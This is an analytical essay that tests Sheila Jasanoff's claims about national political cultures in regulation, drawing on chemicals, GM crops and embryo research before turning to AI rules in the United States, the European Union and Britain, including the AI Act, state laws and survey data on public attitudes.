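In Douglas and Wildavsky's functional theory, people in bureaucracies tend to believe that rules can manage nature, while people in markets tend to believe that nature will recover by itself. Jasanoff objects that the theory ties people too rigidly to the beliefs of their institutions. It can't easily explain why industry became greener in the late twentieth century, or why German environmentalists gave up their outright opposition to biotechnology.

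Interpretive theories allow people's understanding of events to change as knowledge changes. Jasanoff gives no comparable list of failings for these theories, but one obvious failing is that an analyst who already knows what a country decided can usually find a cultural meaning that fits the decision.

Jasanoff's book *Designs on Nature* (2005) developed the interpretive approach into the idea of civic epistemology. She defines this in *Civic Epistemologies* as the culturally specific ways in which the public expects the state to produce, test and use knowledge. The idea shifts attention from officials to the public they have to convince.

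Americans expect opposing experts to test each other's claims in the open. Jasanoff (2002), in *Citizens At Risk*, suggests that Americans trust science as a basis for policy because they can easily challenge it. The British expect evidence that ordinary people can see for themselves, presented by people with a record of public service. Germans expect a committee that includes every important point of view.

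Research on human embryos illustrates the British expectation. A committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended allowing experiments only in the first fourteen days, before a visible line of cells called the primitive streak appears. Most biologists regarded development as continuous, but almost everyone concerned accepted a line they could observe and understand. Germany instead drew a legal line, banning the creation of embryos for research and letting scientists import only stem cells created abroad before a fixed date.

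### Does this rescue the claim?

In 2013 Jasanoff asked why Europeans had seemed less worried than Americans about chemicals in the 1970s but more worried about GM crops in the 1990s. She answered that countries differ in the "how" of regulation, meaning the way they reason in public, as well as the "what." On this view, culture shapes how a state justifies its decisions but does not determine how strict they are.

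This explains how the same habits can lead to opposite results. If American officials rely on science for authority, they will tend to be strict when animal tests point to cancer and lenient when leading biologists vouch for a technique. It also explains how Britain could be permissive about embryos and hostile to GM crops.

If a culture can produce both strict and lenient rules, evidence of how strict a country's rules are cannot refute the theory. The 1980s books tried to explain why governments controlled the same hazards differently. The revised claim can explain how those governments argued, but explaining what they decided also requires considering other factors, such as scandals, party politics or the state of the science.

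Jasanoff herself sometimes explains a policy by something other than political culture. President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, which doesn't fit her picture of the United States as a country that encourages innovation. She attributes the policy to his need to hold an electoral coalition together. She may well be right, but this is the kind of case-by-case explanation she criticised as ad hoc in 2000.

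The revised claim can still be tested against procedure, with mixed results. American officials defended GM crops by appealing to science, as the studies of chemicals would suggest. But rival experts mostly did not battle over the crops as they had over chemicals, and Jasanoff herself calls the crops' introduction largely uncontested.

British procedure changed more. Committees had settled disputes over chemicals in private, but Britain held a national debate, called *GM Nation?*, on GM crops. Jasanoff sees continuity in the Food Standards Agency, which the government created in 2000 and put under an experienced scientist, because Britain was again relying on trusted individuals. A critic could just as reasonably treat *GM Nation?* as a break with the past. To settle the matter, Jasanoff would have to say in advance what change in procedure would count as a change in culture.

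European governments avoided formal calculation in the 1980s, but Wiener and colleagues point out that the EU began assessing the costs and benefits of its rules in 2001, at least two decades after the United States did. If European officials came to rely on such calculations as heavily as American officials do, and had to defend them in court as often, even the narrower claim would be hard to sustain.

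## Artificial intelligence: the claim applied to the US, the EU and the UK

American, European and British officials read much the same research on AI and deal with many of the same companies, yet their rules differ widely. Several scholars explain these differences much as Jasanoff explained those in chemical regulation. In *How national narratives drive AI policy*, Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) trace the differences between the United States, China and the EU to each one's historically rooted stories about identity and the proper role of government in technology.

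The 1985 and 1986 books seem to have had little direct influence on this literature. Scholars of AI who draw on Jasanoff mostly use a later idea, the sociotechnical imaginary, which means a shared, institutionally backed vision of the future that a technology should bring about.

### National visions of AI

In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) compared 14 strategy papers, speeches and other official texts from the United States, Germany, France and China, mostly from 2017 to 2020. They read the texts closely, grouped the recurring themes and worked out how these fitted together. They cite Jasanoff's 2009 article with Sang-Hyun Kim on imaginaries and her 2015 work on the same idea.

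All four governments gave nearly the same account of AI: it is inevitable, the country must adopt it, and the uncertain future requires leadership. But they wanted different things from AI. Germany linked it to manufacturing and constitutional values, and France to medicine, clean transport and human flourishing. The Trump administration promised to remove barriers for American industry and workers, while China described AI as a tool for keeping social order.

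This supports Jasanoff's point about framing, but it doesn't explain the rules. Strategy papers are partly advertising, and Bareis and Katzenbach attribute the different visions to culture, politics and economics without separating their effects.

Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision-Making*, address regulation more directly. They read policy papers, proposals and government statements from 2020 to early 2025, using the policy scholar Carol Bacchi's method of identifying what problem a policy assumes and what it leaves out. The method resembles Jasanoff's use of framing but comes from a different tradition. They found that American officials worried about an "innovation gap" and treated regulation as part of the problem, while EU officials worried about a "trust deficit" and expected regulation to help people accept AI.

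Their best evidence for a lasting American approach is that it survived several changes of government. In its 1997 policy on internet commerce, the Clinton administration said that the private sector should lead. The first Trump administration told agencies to avoid regulatory overreach, and even the Biden administration relied largely on voluntary frameworks. But these policies all concern digital technology. An approach rooted in political culture should appear on other issues too, and the American agencies that regulated carcinogens in the 1970s did not wait for industry to lead.

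Jasanoff's own remarks on AI raise the same difficulty. In 2024 she criticised vague talk of AI as a threat and said that America prefers accelerators to brakes. That describes recent federal AI policy well, but not the government that suspended the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin. In 2026 she offered seven questions to ask about experts.

In *A question of style?*, Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026) use the concept of regulatory style, which is close to the concept in the 1985 book. They found that the EU tries to anticipate risks with one comprehensive set of rules, while American lawmakers act sector by sector or once a specific risk is clearly present. They judge the American approach stricter in practice because it is easier to enforce. In an earlier abstract, *A Question of (Regulatory) Style?*, they treat style as something to be explained and consider pressure groups, attitudes to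 risk and federalism as possible causes. This is more cautious than treating a national style as the cause of the rules.

### The rules in December 2026

The EU has the most detailed law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, classifies uses of AI as unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk (Al-Maamari 2025, *Between Innovation and Oversight*). The Act bans the unacceptable uses and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those for biometric identification. Limited-risk systems mainly carry disclosure duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate rules.

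Legislators assigned the risk classes by type of use, although the names suggest measurements. Al-Maamari cites a study of more than 100 AI systems by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, which rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk and could not classify the other 40%. European governments also preferred qualitative judgments to calculated risks when they regulated carcinogens. This similarity is weak evidence that the preference has lasted, because nobody has a dose-response curve for AI, and the American rules don't rest on one either.

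Much of the Act does not yet apply. In 2026 the EU amended it through the Digital Omnibus package. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties for standalone high-risk systems will now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for other high-risk systems in August 2028. The bans have applied since February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025 and the disclosure duties since August 2026.

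The amendments reduced the burden on smaller organisations but widened the restrictions on sexual deepfakes, according to the policy scholar Philip Haynes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* because they mainly buy time.

Britain has no comparable law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes Britain as relying on existing regulators, each responsible for its own sector. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, deals with AI in finance. In 2023 the government set up the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to study and test advanced models rather than regulate them.

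*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) dates Britain's split from the EU approach to between 2019 and 2022, when ministers adopted a "pro-innovation" policy and promised to make the country "a global AI superpower." Leaving so much to specialist regulators resembles the informal British approach described in the chemicals studies. But in those studies Britain was closer to France and West Germany than to the United States, and on AI it has moved away from France and Germany. The split came as Britain was leaving the EU, so recent politics explains its timing better than an old habit does.

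The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on AI. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. The federal government now relies heavily on voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

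Binding American rules come mostly from the states. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), state legislatures introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. California now requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety practices. New York combines incident reporting with an oversight office, and in July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits.

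The table sets out the three approaches on Jasanoff's five dimensions.

| Dimension | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Federal: losing the lead in innovation. States: accidents and misuse, especially with advanced models | Lack of public trust, and dangers to safety and rights | Missing out on growth, with risks that differ by sector |
| Style of regulation | Voluntary federal commitments alongside state laws, investigations and lawsuits | One binding law that sets duties in advance | Existing regulators working under existing law |
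| Acceptable evidence | Audits, incident reports and documents that investigators demand | Technical documentation and checks against the Act's requirements, often by the company itself | Whatever each regulator normally requires, plus government tests of advanced models |
| Forms of expertise | Company safety teams, outside auditors and lawyers | Company engineers, standards specialists and officials | Sector specialists and government model testers |
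| Nature of standards | Federal pledges, with enforceable duties in some states | Uniform duties that increase with the risk class | Mostly guidance and general law, varying by sector |

### Where the American fights have moved

On AI, the two sides have almost swapped the positions they held on chemicals, at least at the federal level. The EU has the detailed statute, and the White House accord resembles the European bargaining that Brickman described, with no public hearing or lawsuit. But unions sat on the British and German committees, while all six parties that Reuters lists are technology companies.

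The adversarial style has continued outside the accord. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents on the two companies' safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Both companies were also making commitments to the White House.

Private parties are suing too. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that a federal appeals court rejected ROSS Intelligence's claim that training a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries was fair use. Anthropic settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion.

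The federal government is also in conflict with the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order that threatened to withhold federal money from states with conflicting laws. According to *US states pass AI laws despite federal pushback* (2026), the order also created a task force to challenge state laws in court. The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the order with narrowing or rolling back legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but California, New York and Illinois went ahead.

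Brickman's point about divided power helps explain this, but the scientific disputes he described have not occurred, because no federal agency has written a general rule on AI for rival experts to challenge. The disputes so far are mainly about copyright, consumer protection and who has the authority to regulate. Scientific disputes could arise if outside audits start to determine which models companies may sell, because each side would then have a reason to hire its own experts.

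The state laws also show how easily an analyst can attribute a rule to a culture. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Congress to stop the "Europeanization" of American technology policy (Thierer's testimony, *AI at a Crossroads*). The GW commentary also sees a resemblance to the AI Act. But it treats a draft congressional bill, which would build on the three states' laws, as part of the American tradition of consumer product safety law. The draft would require an independent assessment where the EU often accepts a company's own declaration. If analysts can describe the same requirements as either a European import or an American tradition, the content of those requirements reveals little about culture.

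### Whose culture does an EU law express?

*Controlling Chemicals* compared Britain, France and West Germany as separate countries. The AI Act applies to France and Germany alike, although Bareis and Katzenbach found that the two governments had different visions of AI. Jasanoff has compared the United States with the EU as a whole, so she doesn't limit culture to nations. But anyone who says the Act expresses European culture still has to explain where that culture is found.

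The single market may explain the design of the EU AI Act better than any special European fear of AI. In *European artificial intelligence policy as digital single market making*, Krarup and Horst (2023) argue that EU policy treats free competition and data flows as compatible with ethical AI, and even as reinforcing it. The form of the Act supports this explanation. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst (2026) show that legislators built it on Europe's product safety rules. The EU often uses such rules to let goods cross borders.

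In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) compare EU and American law on privacy, cybersecurity, health care, employment and misinformation. They argue that the EU uses the language of rights mainly to manage risk and keep its institutions stable, and they trace this to Europe's long effort to hold many separate states together. Their account suits the EU better than a theory of national character would. But a centuries-old need for stability can't by itself explain why the EU passed the AI Act in 2024 and postponed parts of it two years later.

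People within Europe also disagreed about the law. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises a 2023 study by Bakiner of 302 responses to the draft Act, which found that different groups had conflicting ideas about what AI is and how far the law should steer it. The paper itself uses Jasanoff's 2015 account of imaginaries to compare camps in the AI debate. It analyses one text each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears human extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster progress, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which opposes present harms to marginalised communities. All three texts come from the United States, so visions within one country can differ at least as much as those of different governments.

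The most defensible version of the claim is that the Act reflects how EU institutions usually work, which is by making common rules for a market, setting duties in advance and sharing enforcement with member states. This version fits Jasanoff's definition of political culture, but it is also close to the structural theories she found too limited.

### Similar publics, different rules

Public support for regulating AI is similar in the United States, Britain and Germany, which suggests that the differences in their rules don't reflect what each public wants. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including about 2,000 in each of these three. They asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.54 in Britain, 5.40 in the United States and 5.30 in Germany,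 where the AI Act applies. The largest gap, between Britain and Germany, is about a sixth of the standard deviation within either country.

Lundgren and Tallberg also showed each person nine pairs of invented proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Across all seven countries, people chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often when it aimed at safety. This preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, where people also preferred rules written by governments to rules written by firms. The British and Germans favoured international rules, but the Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones.

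About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them hardly changed the results. A bigger limitation is that almost anyone can agree that AI needs regulation without agreeing on what to regulate. The paired proposals partly address this by making respondents choose, though only between broad options.

A defender of Jasanoff can reply that political culture lies more in institutions than in opinions. According to the publisher's description, Jasanoff's 1986 book looked for it in how experts, policymakers and the public deal with one another. Lundgren and Tallberg didn't ask whether people would trust a committee, a court or a private auditor, so their survey doesn't test Jasanoff's later idea of civic epistemology.

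The reply is fair, since Jasanoff included institutions in her definition long before this survey. But accepting it means giving up the popular version of the cultural explanation, that American rules are light because Americans want them light. When similar publics get different rules, the cause must lie in the institutions or in who has influence over them.

### A shared softening, and the influence of industry

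Governments have also been moving in the same direction. Mark and Morison found that after 2024 the United States, the EU and China all began to put innovation ahead of precaution. After their article was published, the EU decided to delay its rules for high-risk AI, which fits the trend. The Illinois audit law and the EU's wider restrictions on deepfakes do not fit it, so the shift away from precaution is only partial.

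A shared shift suggests a shared cause, such as competition for investment. Like Vogel's reversal, it is hard to explain by a political culture that stays constant. The two sides softened in different ways. An American president cancelled a predecessor's order, while the EU amended a law, keeping most of the duties but moving the dates. This difference is not very informative, though, because any government has to change its policy through its own institutions.

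Industry influence may explain more. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicted laxer rules in the United States partly because Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft had more political influence there than in the EU. At the state level, *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports, found that industry had disproportionate weight on the committees and that the reports largely ignored the option of slowing or refusing AI. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier safety bill for advanced models after opponents warned that it would hurt competitiveness.

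Yet California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that bind the most powerful AI companies. Influence alone does not explain why those companies got voluntary terms from the White House but mandatory audits from Illinois. Divided government helps explain the difference, because a company that wins over a president must still deal with state legislatures. To separate the effects of the two causes, researchers could compare how much Brussels, London, Washington and the state capitals each conceded when the same companies lobbied them on similar proposals.
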